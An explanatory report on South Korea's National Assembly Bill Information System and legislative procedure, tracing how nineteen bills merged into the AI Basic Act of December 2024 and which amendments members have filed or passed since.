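# Korea's National Assembly Bill Information System as a record of AI legislation

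## What does the Bill Information System record, and how does a bill move through it?

The Bill Information System (의안정보시스템) is the public online database of bills in the National Assembly, South Korea's parliament. It holds bills from members, committees and the government, along with committee reports on them and the outcome of each bill. The Assembly has one chamber of 300 members, who serve four-year terms. Its administrative arm, the Secretariat, runs the database, according to Wikipedia's article *National Assembly (South Korea)*. The database includes the drafts behind the AI Basic Act, the general law on artificial intelligence that the Assembly passed in December 2024.

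Kim and Seol (2013) described the database fairly fully in *A Study on Online Services of the National Assembly's Archival Information*, a survey of what the Assembly put online. The Bill Information System was then one of eight parts of a larger legislative website. Other parts held the minutes, budget papers, statutes and video of sittings. "Bill" covered budgets, accounts and motions of consent as well as draft laws. Users could search for a bill in several ways, open the committee's report on it, and browse separate lists of pending and settled bills. The list of settled bills gave each bill's number, title, filing date, decision date and result. There were also petitions, statistics and a glossary. Kim and Seol criticized the website as a whole for offering little beyond search and viewing, and for linking related records poorly. For example, the same budget reports appeared in two of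 its parts.

Members also treat the database as an archive. On 27 May 2024, two days before the 21st Assembly's term ended, Kim Woong of the People Power Party filed an "Electronic Human Rights Bill" that dealt with AI as a subject of rights and obligations. It had no chance of passing. Kim explained in Asia Business Daily's *Feel Free to Copy* that the system would keep the bill and someone else could copy it later.

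### What a bill's entry contains

Every bill has a seven-digit number, and the first two digits give the Assembly's term. Bill 2200543 therefore belongs to the 22nd Assembly, which opened on 30 May 2024.

Besides a bill's number, the system records names, dates and results. The clearest list of these fields is in *60,925 South Korean National Assembly bills (20th-22nd) with full propose-reason texts* (2026), a dataset by Kyusik Yang, a political scientist at New York University. It covers every bill that members filed between 2016 and February 2026. For each bill, it lists the title, the lead proposer, the other signatories and the committee in charge. It also gives the dates when the bill was filed, referred to the committee, taken up there and decided there. Three more dates cover the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which checks other committees' bills before the final vote, and a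 last one marks the final decision. Separate fields give the result in each of the two committees and in the Assembly as a whole, so a reader can see how far a bill got.

Computer programs can also retrieve most of this through the Assembly's open-data service, on what the National Assembly Library calls the National Assembly Information Disclosure Portal. Yang's guide, *Korean Legislative Data for Researchers*, describes a free service that requires only a registration key. It covers members' bills from the 16th Assembly (2000) onward, with co-signatories, committee memberships, and the yes, no and abstain totals of plenary votes (votes of the whole Assembly).

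The open-data service leaves out the proposal reason (제안이유), in which the proposers explain what they want to change and why. That text is on each bill's own page, so Yang had to write a program that opened the pages one at a time. It recovered the text for 99.4% of the bills. Half of the passages are 468 characters or shorter, about a paragraph of Korean. The service also lists at most 100 proposers per bill, so its lists are incomplete for 208 bills with mass signatures.

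### From filing to the committee's vote

The Ministry of Government Legislation (법제처), which vets the government's own draft laws, gives the most detailed account of the procedure in a manual for officials. The description below relies mainly on the manual's chapter about the Assembly, *법률안의 국회심의* (2026). *LegiGPT* (2025), which analyzes transport bills with a language model, outlines the process in four steps: introduction, the standing committee, the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, and the floor.

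A member's bill must be signed by at least ten members, including the proposer. They attach the reason for the proposal and a summary of the main contents. A partial amendment bill (일부개정법률안), which changes some articles of an existing act, also needs a table comparing the old and new wording. A bill that calls for public spending needs a cost estimate. A bill normally names one lead proposer, but members of different parliamentary groups who file together may name up to three.

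The signatures on a member's bill do not show who wrote it. According to the ministry, some members draft their own bills. Others work from a text supplied by the government or a third party, or submit a draft from an association or their party's policy staff. None of the fields in Yang's list distinguishes these cases.

The Secretariat's bills office receives the bill. The Speaker reports it to the plenary and refers it to the committee in charge of the subject, which for AI is normally the Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee. If the bill touches another committee's field, the Speaker also sends it to that committee and sets a deadline for its opinion.

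The next stage is public notice (입법예고), in which the committee's chair publishes the bill's purpose and main contents in the Assembly's gazette or online. The notice lasts at least 10 days for a partial amendment and at least 15 for a new act or a complete revision. Of the nine amendments to the AI Basic Act that members filed between 22 June and 3 August 2026, two were in public notice on 7 August and seven had gone to the committee, as Ahn (안, 2026) reported in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*.

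The committee must wait 15 days after referral before taking up a bill, or 20 for a new act, unless it votes that the matter is urgent. If it has still not taken up the bill after a further 30 days, the bill counts as taken up at the committee's next meeting, unless the chair and the parties' lead members on the committee agree otherwise. The Assembly added this rule in 2012, after repeated clashes between the parties over whether to put bills on the agenda.

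Before that meeting, the committee's expert staff write the review report (검토보고서). The report covers the reasons for the bill, its problems, and its potential benefits and drawbacks, and members must have it 48 hours before the committee takes up the bill. It is often the first assessment on file by anyone other than the bill's supporters.

At the committee meeting, the proposer explains the bill, the staff present their report, and members hold a general debate in which they can also question ministers. For a new act or a complete revision, the committee must hold a hearing unless it votes to skip it. The bill then goes to a subcommittee, where members work on the wording and can demand documents from the government or draft a replacement text. The full committee then votes on the subcommittee's result. Approval requires a majority of its members to be present and a majority of those present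 to vote in favour. New acts must be read article by article before the vote, but the committee can skip this reading for a partial amendment.

When members file several bills on the same subject, later ones can skip some committee steps. Under Article 58(4) of the National Assembly Act, if a new bill relates directly to one that a subcommittee already has, the committee chair can send the new bill straight there after consulting the parties' lead members. The committee then skips the formal taking-up, the proposer's explanation, the review report and the general debate, and the subcommittee considers the bills together. A later bill may therefore have no review report of its own, and the subcommittee may be considering it even if its taking-up date is blank.

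### How several bills become one

A committee can approve a bill unchanged, amend it, or replace it. The replacement, called a committee alternative (위원회 대안), is a new bill in the name of the committee's chair. It keeps the general purpose of what it replaces but changes the contents or structure.

In the ministry's example, four bills to partially amend the Road Traffic Act are pending before the Public Administration and Security Committee, one from the government and three from members. The committee examines them, combines them into a single text and adopts it as the committee's alternative, with the chair as proposer. The alternative then moves towards the plenary without returning to the committee for review, because the committee has already done that work. The committee decides not to send the four original bills any further, and all four are discarded.

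The formal outcome for each original bill is "discarded as reflected in the alternative" (대안반영폐기). Although the Korean term ends with the word for "discarded", the bill usually has not been defeated. The ministry notes that committees seldom reject a bill outright, and that when they decline to send one on, they have usually replaced it with an alternative. The main outcomes are listed below.

| Outcome | In English | What happened |
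|---|---|---|
| 원안가결 | Passed as proposed | The bill went through with at most small corrections of wording or form |
| 수정가결 | Passed as amended | Members changed parts of it but kept its purpose |
| 대안반영폐기 | Discarded as reflected in the alternative | A committee alternative replaced it |
| 부결 | Rejected | A majority voted it down with no alternative in its place |
| 임기만료폐기 | Discarded at the end of the term | The Assembly's four years ran out first |

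After a committee rejects a bill, thirty members can still force it onto the plenary's agenda if they ask within seven days after the rejection is reported to the plenary, not counting recesses.

A committee can merge bills with different titles, or combine amendments and a proposed new act into one new act. It can also write an alternative to a single bill, typically because it wants to change articles that the original would not have changed. The outcome label is the same in all these cases and does not show how much of a particular bill survived.

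The label makes a large difference to any count of success. For the 21st Assembly (2020–2024), Asia Business Daily reported 2,963 bills passed out of 25,857 in *21st National Assembly Bill Passage Rate Lowest at 11.4%*, but 9,450 bills "processed" out of about 25,800 in *21st National Assembly Bill Passage Rate at 36%, Worst Record*. Merged bills probably explain much of the gap, because they have had a decision but have not passed in their own name. In *의원발의법률안 심사에서 대안반영폐기법률안의 처리에 관한 검토*, a study of members' bills that ended in alternatives, Bae (배영덕) argues that the pass rate was a better measure when the Assembly mostly approved bills that the executive had prepared.

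Yang's collection has 23,655 bills for the 21st Assembly, about 2,200 fewer than the newspaper's total, because it covers only members' bills. It leaves out committee alternatives, which the chair submits on the committee's behalf. A search for the road-traffic case in such a collection would find three discarded bills but not the text that went forward.

### From the committee to the statute book

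When the committee finishes with a bill, it sends the Speaker an examination report (심사보고서). The ministry lists thirteen headings for the report, including the dates of filing, referral and decision; summaries of the review report and the general debate; the subcommittee's work; any minority opinion; and the result. This is probably the most useful single document for tracing a bill, and the committee must submit one even for a bill it does not send to the plenary.

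The bill then goes to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, which checks whether it conflicts with the constitution or other laws, whether its articles contradict each other, and whether its terms are exact and consistent. Since a 2021 amendment, the National Assembly Act has expressly barred the committee from going beyond these checks. The amendment also shortened the committee's time limit from 120 days to 60. If it exceeds the limit without good reason, the original committee can ask the Speaker to bring the bill to the plenary. If the parties' lead members on the original committee disagree about asking, three-fifths of that committee must approve the request in a secret ballot. The original committee must include any changes made by the Legislation and Judiciary Committee in its examination report.

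The Assembly can fast-track a bill that the parties are deadlocked over if three-fifths of all its members, or of the committee in charge, vote to do so. The committee in charge then has 180 days to examine the bill, and the Legislation and Judiciary Committee has 90. If either committee runs out of time, the bill counts as examined and moves to the next stage automatically, so a stage date on a fast-track bill may mark an expired deadline rather than a decision.

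In the plenary, the committee chair reports on the bill, and members debate it and vote. A simple majority of those present is enough to pass it, and the result is rarely close. *Issue-Specific Polarization and Cohesion in a Multi-Party Legislature* (2026), an analysis of roll calls, reports that in the 17th Assembly (2004–2008) an average of 96.1% of votes on bills that reached the floor were in favour. It attributes this to bargaining in committee, where members amend or withdraw contested provisions before a bill is scheduled. Those figures are old, but in 2026 the ministry likewise says that the plenary hardly ever objects to a bill that has cleared its standing committee. A lopsided tally on a bill's page is therefore weak evidence that the bill was uncontested, and the committee papers are a better place to look for disagreement.

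After the vote, staff check the text for misprints, missing amendments and wrong cross-references, and the Speaker sends it to the government. The Assembly can let the Speaker or a committee correct numbering and wording before then, as long as the substance stays the same. The bill then goes directly to the State Council, the cabinet that the President chairs, skipping the usual vice-ministers' meeting, according to the ministry's *법제처 심사 후의 입법절차* (2026). The prime minister and the ministers concerned countersign, and the President approves. Publication in the official gazette completes promulgation, the last step in the sequence in the ministry's *법제처의 심사* (2026). The constitution allows 15 days for all this, counted from the day the text reaches the government. On the website that Kim and Seol described, the section for statutes showed the dates of promulgation and entry into force next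 to the bill number, so a reader could trace an act in force back to its bill.

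## How did nineteen AI bills become one act in December 2024?

The AI Basic Act followed more than four years of failed attempts. The Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) dates the first bill to July 2020, early in the 21st Assembly. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill* dates the proposal to December 2022, perhaps counting from a later draft. In June 2023 the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim told clients in *인공지능 관련 주요 법안 발의현황 및 정책 동향* (2023) that ChatGPT had intensified the debate and that bills were being introduced in the Assembly.

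A blog post from just after the term ended, *Is South Korea interested in artificial intelligence at the national level?*, lists twelve AI bills from that Assembly. The bills had different aims. Two promoted AI education, one concerned industrial complexes for AI, and one covered algorithms as well as AI. Most of the others dealt with industry, trust or liability. In May 2024 there was talk of a last-minute agreement between the parties, according to the Asia Business Daily, but all twelve bills expired with the term and members had to start again.

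### The nineteen bills of the 22nd Assembly

In the new Assembly's first six months, members filed the nineteen bills that became the Act. Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) lists all the lead proposers. Five bills came from the ruling People Power Party, twelve from the opposition, and two from members of both sides jointly.

The bill numbers and titles below come from *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), an opinion that four civil society groups submitted on 31 October 2024. The groups were the digital committee of the lawyers' association Minbyun, the Institute for Digital Rights, the Korean Progressive Network Jinbonet and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. They listed eleven bills as pending. A dash marks a bill not on their list.

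| Lead proposer | Side | Bill number | Title, in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn Cheol-soo | Ruling | 2200053 | Fostering the AI industry and securing trust |
| Jeong Jeom-sig | Ruling | 2200543 | AI development and establishing a foundation for trust |
| Cho In-cheol | Opposition | 2200673 | Fostering the AI industry and securing trust |
| Kim Seong-won | Ruling | 2200675 | Fostering the AI industry and securing trust |
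| Min Hyung-bae | Opposition | 2201158 | Basic act on AI technology |
| Kwon Chil-seung | Opposition | 2201399 | Development and use of AI |
| Han Min-soo | Opposition | 2203072 | Basic act on AI |
| Hwang Hee | Opposition | 2203235 | AI responsibility |
| Bae Jun-young | Ruling | 2203297 | Promoting AI development and social responsibility |
| Lee Hoon-ki | Opposition | 2203960 | AI development and securing safety |
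| Kim Woo-young | Opposition | 2204250 | Special act on promoting the AI industry and securing trust |
| Jeong Hee-yong | Ruling | – | – |
| Lee Jeong-heon | Opposition | – | – |
| Hwang Jung-a | Opposition | – | – |
| Lee Hai-min | Opposition | – | – |
| Chung Dong-young | Opposition | – | – |
| Choi Min-hee | Opposition | – | – |
| Jo Seung-rae | Both | – | – |
| Lee In-seon | Both | – | – |

Kwon's bill had fifteen proposers and dates from the first week of July 2024, according to Shin & Kim's *세종Law Focus* (2024), a weekly digest of new bills. Either members filed the eight unnumbered bills in the three weeks between the groups' opinion and the subcommittee's vote on 21 November, or the groups did not count them as general AI bills. Any filed in those weeks could have gone straight to the subcommittee under Article 58(4) of the National Assembly Act.

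### What divided the bills

The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* reported that the ruling party's bills emphasized industrial development and technical support, while the opposition's emphasized trust, ethics and management systems. The party divide is less clear in the groups' article-by-article comparison.

Jeong Jeom-sig's bill makes a useful baseline, because eight of the eleven bills, from both sides, defined high-risk AI in much the same way. Jeong's list covered:

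- energy and drinking water
- health care
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric data in criminal investigations and arrests
- hiring, lending and similar judgements about individuals
- transport
- decisions by public bodies about eligibility or charges

The government could add more fields by presidential decree. A company working with AI in these fields would have to run a risk management plan, keep documents, protect users and put people in charge of the system. It would also have to explain the system's results, as far as technically possible. The bill set no penalty for failing to meet these requirements.

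Hwang Hee's bill required much more. It extended the list to water, gas, heating and electricity networks, to investigation and prosecution, and to immigration and asylum. It also set separate duties for developers and for the businesses that used their systems. Users of high-risk AI could demand an explanation, object to the product or refuse it, and request records. If the company withheld the records, users could apply for an order to release them. None of the other ten bills gave users rights like these.

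Kwon Chil-seung's bill was the only one of the eleven to ban any kind of AI. Its Article 21 carried penalties but left the government to decide by decree which systems to ban, so a member voting for the bill would not have known what it prohibited. The bill itself did set out broad exceptions to the ban. It also left the whole high-risk category to a decree.

Kim Woo-young's bill, also from the opposition, mixed strict and permissive rules. It was the only one to define general-purpose foundation models, which many products can build on. Companies responsible for high-risk foundation models would have to report on their training data, safety tests and cybersecurity. Yet Article 14 set out a principle of "allow first, regulate later" (우선허용, 사후규제). Article 11 of the bill from Kim Seong-won of the ruling party set out the same principle. According to the four groups, the 21st Assembly had already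 deleted such a clause after civil society objected.

A sponsor's party therefore did not reliably predict a bill's contents. Like Kwon and Hwang, Ahn Cheol-soo of the ruling party included non-discrimination and transparency in his bill's basic principles, while most opposition bills left them out. Cho In-cheol and Kim Seong-won, from opposing parties, filed bills with the same title and bill numbers only two apart.

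The two sides hardly differed on penalties. None of the eleven bills punished a company for neglecting its high-risk duties. Most punished only officials and committee members who leaked secrets. The bills from Bae Jun-young and Lee Hoon-ki added a penalty for misusing the name of a planned AI policy centre. Those from Cho, Han Min-soo and Kim Woo-young let the science minister recommend that a company comply, but the company could ignore this.

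### The civil society opinion and the industry's position

The missing penalties were one of the four groups' main complaints. The groups doubted that companies would take their duties seriously without penalties, and thought the duties were too vague to enforce anyway. They proposed more specific duties, such as keeping logs, assessing training data and reporting accidents. They welcomed the impact assessment in Lee Hoon-ki's bill, but the bill only required companies to make an effort to carry one out.

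The groups also found the definitions unclear. If a hospital used a diagnostic system that another company built, most of the bills left it unclear whether the hospital counted as an AI business or as a user, and the patient might not count as either. The same problem arises when a welfare office uses AI to decide who receives a benefit, because the decision affects the applicant, who never uses the system. This is the groups' strongest argument, because a duty to protect "users" does little for that applicant if the office is the user. Even Hwang's bill gave its rights to users, so the groups could not tell whether it covered everyone a system affected.

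The groups wanted the high-risk list to include AI in education, elections, courts, emotion recognition, military and intelligence work, and products with a large effect on safety. They also wanted an independent regulator. All eleven bills put the Ministry of Science and ICT in charge, and the groups said the ministry had favoured industrial growth and shown little interest in safety or human rights.

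According to the groups, the ministry answered that AI was still at an early stage and needed as little regulation as possible, and that penalties required social consensus. The groups asked why the rest of the law did not require consensus too. They also pointed to harm that had already happened, including a November 2023 case in which an industrial robot mistook a worker for a box and crushed the worker to death. It is unclear whether Jeong's list of fields would have covered that robot.

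Companies wanted a short law. They wanted one at all because, according to the Korea Times, they had struggled with separate AI policies from different ministries. At the Assembly's hearing on 24 September, Bae Kyung-hoon, the head of LG's AI research institute, proposed a minimal set of standards that the Assembly could refine later. Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, likewise recommended basic principles for all sectors and separate rules for each one.

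Both the groups and the companies thought the law was thin, but the groups saw that as a reason to wait and the companies saw it as a reason to go ahead. Industry figures commented in December, though not in direct reply to the groups. One industry official said in the Asia Business Daily's *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'* that there was little disagreement because the Act contained "only basic content", and that companies would react badly if later policies turned into regulation. Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the AI startup FortyTwoMaru, wanted the Assembly to pass the law quickly and discuss copyright and portrait rights afterwards.

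### From the hearing to the final vote

The hearing was the new Assembly's first major discussion of AI law, and ten bills were on file at the time. Choi Min-hee, who chaired the Science and ICT Committee, called for a unified bill. Choi was also the lead proposer of one of the nineteen bills.

On 13 November the policy chiefs of the ruling and opposition parties agreed on an AI Basic Act. Eight days later the committee's subcommittee merged the nineteen bills into one text. The Asia Business Daily reported that the subcommittee left out provisions on banned AI because companies feared excessive regulation. The merged text also adopted the term "high-impact AI" for systems that earlier bills had called high-risk.

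The full committee approved the text on 26 November, again with support from both sides. The Asia Business Daily's *Science and ICT Committee Approves AI Basic Act* reported that a final vote was expected as early as 28 November. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee did not take up the bill until 17 December, two weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law.

According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*, members at that meeting agreed that the law should pass quickly. But Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party objected to Article 4(2), which exempted AI for defence or national security and left the details to a presidential decree. Kim thought this could exempt almost anything. Kim cited reports that someone had tracked lawmakers' locations during the "recent insurrection" and asked whether the exemption might cover such a use. Science minister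 Yoo Sang-im replied that a basic law should stay basic and that the Assembly could regulate defence AI separately. Yoo gave the same answer when Kim suggested treating defence AI as high-impact.

Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party objected to Article 40, which let the ministry open a fact-finding investigation when it discovered or suspected a violation, or when someone reported one. He complained that this power was not in the original text and had been added in the committee alternative. The civil society comparison supports his point for the eleven bills it covers, since the closest power listed there is the minister's power to recommend compliance. But a committee alternative may add new matter, so his complaint was more about good practice than a breach of procedure, and the clause stayed in.

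The copyright dispute was partly within the government. Jeong Hyang-mi, who headed the culture ministry's copyright bureau, asked for a new paragraph requiring generative AI developers to disclose a list of their training data. The four groups had made a similar request in October. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party called the addition unacceptable and unnecessary, because special provisions in other laws already took precedence over the bill. Yoo said that Prime Minister Han Duck-soo had settled the matter that morning and that the bureau chief had bypassed the proper hierarchy. The committee approved the bill the same day.

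Despite disputes the previous week, the plenary passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*.

Press coverage could confuse readers looking for the bill that passed. The Asia Business Daily's *Jo Incheol* reported that the plenary had passed Cho In-cheol's bill under its original title. The plenary had in fact passed the committee alternative, which replaced nineteen bills, including Cho's. Neither the ministry's press release nor Shin & Kim's note on the vote gives the alternative's bill number, so readers starting from either have to search by title.

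### What the Act requires and which proposals survived

The Act requires the science minister to draw up a national AI plan every three years and provides for government support for research, training data, data centres and small companies. Businesses must tell users in advance when a product or service runs on high-impact or generative AI, and must label AI-generated output, including deepfakes. Operators of AI above a certain scale must manage risks throughout the system's life and report the results to the minister. Any AI business must check whether its system is high-impact. If it is, the business must have plans for managing risk, explaining results and protecting users, along with human oversight and records. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000 at the time.

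The fines make Article 40 more important than it first looks. According to Shin & Kim, a company can be fined directly for failing to give users advance notice or to appoint a Korean representative. A company that neglects the high-impact duties can be fined only for disobeying a ministry order to stop or correct the violation, which must follow an investigation. Without Article 40, which Park opposed, those duties would have had about as little force as the ones the four groups had criticized in October.

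The table compares proposals in the eleven bills with the Act as passed.

| Proposal | Bills that included it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| National AI committee under the President | Ahn, Jeong Jeom-sig, Cho, Lee Hoon-ki, Kim Woo-young | In the Act (Article 7) |
| AI safety institute | Ahn, Jeong Jeom-sig | In the Act (Article 12) |
| Industry promotion association | Ahn, Cho, Kim Seong-won | In the Act (Article 26) |
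| Labels on AI-generated content | Ahn, Jeong Jeom-sig, Min, Han, Bae, Lee Hoon-ki | In the Act (Article 31) |
| Safety duties for generative or general-purpose AI | Jeong Jeom-sig, Kim Woo-young | Changed to cover AI above a certain scale (Article 32) |
| Impact assessment | Lee Hoon-ki | In the Act, still only as a duty to make an effort (Article 35) |
| Banned AI | Kwon | Dropped |

The subcommittee probably dropped Hwang's proposed rights for users, the "allow first, regulate later" principle, and the emergency stop function that Cho had proposed for AI products. None of the three appears in Shin & Kim's summary or the Ministry of Science and ICT's.

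Jeong Jeom-sig's bill most closely matches the final text. The Act's Korean title is Jeong's title with the word "basic" added, and the duties for high-impact AI in Article 34 follow Jeong's Article 28 almost item by item. Seven other bills had similar duties, so the match does not prove that the subcommittee worked from Jeong's draft. It does suggest that the merger kept what most of the bills shared and dropped the more demanding proposals that only one member had made. Yang Seung-yeop (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, likewise judged that the Act combines European concern for basic rights with an American emphasis on industry, and leans towards industry.

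The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2025) lists the law as Act No. 20676, promulgated on 21 January 2025. Companies and the government then had a year to prepare before it took effect on 22 January 2026.

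## Which amendments have been proposed since, and which became law?

The National Assembly has amended the AI Basic Act at least twice since passing it, first in December 2025 and again in autumn 2026. Both amendments mostly support the AI industry and the public sector's use of AI. Members have also filed bills that would tighten or loosen companies' duties, but these were still in committee as of the latest reports.

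### The spring 2025 bills and the first amendment

Bills to amend the Act reached the Assembly before it took effect. Bill 2209896 was proposed on 17 April 2025, three months after promulgation. Digital Policy Alert's *Partial amendment to Basic Act on Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an entry in an international tracker of digital regulation, classes it as a design requirement for AI development. Bill 2210633 followed on 29 May. Digital Policy Alert's *Partial amendment to Basic Act on the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) files it under the governance of AI authorities, the public bodies that oversee AI. These labels give a bill's subject but not its direction, since a bill about design requirements could tighten or relax them. The two bill numbers are 737 apart, which roughly indicates how many bills of all kinds the Assembly received in those six weeks.

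On 30 December 2025 the plenary passed an amendment that combined nine bills. That number comes from the Ministry of Science and ICT, as reported by the regulatory news service MLex in *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025). The tracker lists both spring bills as still under deliberation, so it does not show whether they were among the nine.

Much of the amendment gave a legal basis to plans that the government had already announced. It renamed the presidential committee on AI and provided for a national AI research institute. It also encouraged public bodies to adopt AI and promised better access for vulnerable groups, including people with disabilities. Choonsik Yoo (2025) writes in *South Korea AI Basic Act amendment approved as President Lee steps up* that the amendment also included measures to prepare for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can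 match people across most tasks.

The government promulgated the amendment as Act No. 21311 on 20 January 2026, two days before the AI Basic Act took effect, so companies never had to operate under the text that the Assembly passed in 2024.

The Act's current table of contents, in the English version from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026), shows three added articles. Korean drafters number an added article by putting a suffix on the number of the article before it. Article 17-2 covers help with the cost of using AI, and Articles 22-2 and 22-3 cover research institutes. All three are in the chapter on technology and industry. The chapter on ethics and trust, which contains the labelling, safety and high-impact duties, has no new articles. The amendment could still have changed wording inside existing articles, but none of the changes that MLex lists concerns companies'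 duties.

The same table of contents lists addenda from Act No. 21065, dated 1 October 2025, so the December amendment was not the first change to the text. The October change was probably technical, made when another law altered the name or powers of a public body named in the Act. If so, a reader searching the Bill Information System only for amendments to the AI Basic Act would miss it.

### The parts that waited until July 2026

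The provisions reorganizing the presidential committee and supporting AI specialists took effect on 22 January 2026 with the rest of the Act. Other provisions needed a presidential decree to fill in the details and did not take effect until 21 July. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) summarizes the draft decree, which the ministry published on 21 May.

The amended Article 3(5) defines vulnerable groups as people who have difficulty using AI products and services, and requires policymakers to involve them and take account of their views. The draft decree defined these groups broadly to include job seekers, women who had interrupted their careers, farmers, fishers, and employees of small and medium-sized companies outside the capital region. The ministry reasoned that people who cannot access expensive, powerful AI may fall behind.

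The draft also set up a procedure for confirming which AI products and services public bodies should consider first when buying. This could matter a good deal to small AI companies that need a first large customer.

Industry's main worry was the criteria for deciding whether a system is high-impact. The business daily Edaily reported this concern in *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), when the July provisions took effect. The December amendment had added benefits for companies but apparently had not resolved the uncertainty about these criteria.

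### The nine bills of summer 2026

The table lists eight of the nine amendments that members filed between 22 June and 3 August 2026, as 안's article describes them. A dash marks a detail missing from both the article and Digital Policy Alert's entries.

| Lead proposer | Party | Filed | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 22 June | Add children and adolescents to the vulnerable groups |
| Kim Hyun | Democratic Party | 25 June | Make companies limit what AI agents may do |
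| Lee Hoon-ki | Democratic Party | 26 June | State that developers may use non-personal training data |
| Kim Woo-young | Democratic Party | 8 July | Exempt simple editing aids from labelling |
| Chae Hyun-il | Democratic Party | 21 July | Require security checks when public bodies use AI |
| Ahn Cheol-soo | People Power Party | 26 July | Divide labelling duties between developers and service companies |
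| Kim Seong-won | People Power Party | 3 August | Let the state designate and manage high-risk models |
| Jeon Jong-deok | Progressive Party | – | Treat AI that manages workers as high-impact |

Ahn's date was a Sunday, so the official filing date may differ. On 7 August, the children's bill was among the seven with the Science and ICT Committee. Kim Seong-won's bill, filed four days earlier, was probably one of the two still in public notice.

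#### Security

Kim Seong-won's bill would add a category to the Act for AI models that could themselves endanger national security or public safety. The state could designate and manage these models, and the bill also provides for a response to cyber threats. The Act's existing high-impact category depends mainly on where a company uses AI, such as in health care or lending.

Kim argued that powerful new models had made these threats real and that the Act had only general rules on high-impact AI. The second claim understates the existing law, because Article 32 already sets safety duties for AI above a certain scale. The proposal would add a state power to single out a model. It is also a change of emphasis for Kim, whose 2024 bill included the principle "allow first, regulate later".

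Kim Hyun's bill would require companies to set limits in advance on the authority of AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. Companies would also have to manage the security risks and malfunctions that can arise when an agent connects to outside systems. For an agent with access to someone's email and bank account, this would presumably mean deciding beforehand which emails it could send and how much money it could spend.

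Chae Hyun-il's bill would require public bodies to carry out a security review before using AI, control its access to their systems and prevent leaks of public data. Chae filed it on the day the new purchasing rules took effect. The two measures are compatible, but under both, public bodies would have to consider AI products first and also check them more carefully.

#### Training data

Lee Hoon-ki's bill would add to the Act the principle that developers may use non-personal data for training. Lee wanted to cover areas that the Personal Information Protection Act does not directly regulate. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act including provisions on use of non-personal training* (2026) also describes the aim as clarifying the legal basis for using such data.

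The Assembly acted on personal data first. On 20 August, the plenary passed an amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act that lets developers use lawfully collected personal data for AI under special conditions, as the news agency Newspim reported in *AI 개발에 개인정보 활용 길 열렸다…개보법 개정안 국회 통과* (2026). One condition concerns cases where pseudonymous or anonymous data is not enough.

Lee's principle might have less effect than it appears to, because much non-personal data, such as news articles and music, is under copyright. If other laws' special provisions take precedence over the AI Basic Act, as Kim Hyun argued in December 2024, developers would still have to comply with copyright law after Lee's bill passed.

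#### Labels on AI-generated content

Kim Woo-young and Ahn Cheol-soo both wanted to change the labelling rules, but they addressed different problems. To reduce the burden on companies, Kim's bill would exempt content from labelling if AI only helped with simple editing, such as generating a background or correcting colours. The bill also has an exemption for cultural products (Digital Policy Alert, *Bill amending AI Basic Act including provisions on AI labelling exemptions*, 2026).

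Ahn's bill would require the developer of an AI system to add a machine-readable label, and a company that builds a service on the system to add one that users can recognize. For a photo app that runs on another firm's image model, the model's developer would embed the machine-readable label and the app company would show the visible one. Under Kim's bill, both companies might be exempt from labelling a photo if the app had only adjusted its colours.

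The committee could easily combine the two bills, but it would find it harder to decide what counts as editing, because a generated background can change what a photograph appears to show. A broad exemption would help app makers but could make labels less effective against deepfakes.

#### Workers and children

Jeon Jong-deok's bill would extend the high-impact category to AI that significantly affects decisions about placing workers in jobs, assigning their tasks or managing them. It would also cover people who provide labour without being employees. Jeon was concerned that employers now use AI well beyond hiring, which could lead to excessive control and threaten job security and working conditions.

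A warehouse worker whose employer uses software to set shifts is in much the same position as the welfare applicant in the civil society groups' 2024 opinion. But Jeon's bill would widen a category whose boundaries companies already found unclear, and none of the other seven bills in the table would clarify them.

The proposal on children would change the purpose of the vulnerable groups category. The existing definition covers people who have trouble using AI. Children may use it very easily, but Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act to expand AI vulnerable groups* (2026) describes a concern that using it may harm them. The bill would have the government make policies to protect children from such harm, which is a different task from helping farmers or job seekers get access.

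### The October 2026 amendment on sharing training data

On 13 October 2026 the cabinet approved an amendment to the AI Basic Act on sharing training data. The headline of 연 (2026), *'AI 데이터의 확보·제공 확대' AI기본법·데이터산업법 개정안 통과*, describes the amendment only as "passed", which readers could easily mistake for a vote in the Assembly, but the article specifies that the cabinet passed it.

The cabinet considers bills at two points, before the government submits its own bills to the Assembly and after the Assembly passes a bill and sends it to the government for promulgation. It almost certainly considered this amendment at the second point, because the ministry expected the amendment to take effect in April 2027, six months after promulgation. The plenary must therefore have already voted, most likely on 1 October, when it passed about 60 bills, according to Edaily's *'영업익 5% 과징금' 산안법 개정안 국회 통과…野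 "도 지나쳐" 반발(종합)* (2026). That date would fit the 15-day limit for promulgation. The reports of the cabinet meeting do not give the plenary's tally or identify the original bills, so a reader would need to look these up in the Bill Information System.

None of the eight summer bills in the table covers this subject, so unless the ninth did, the amendment came from a separate set of proposals.

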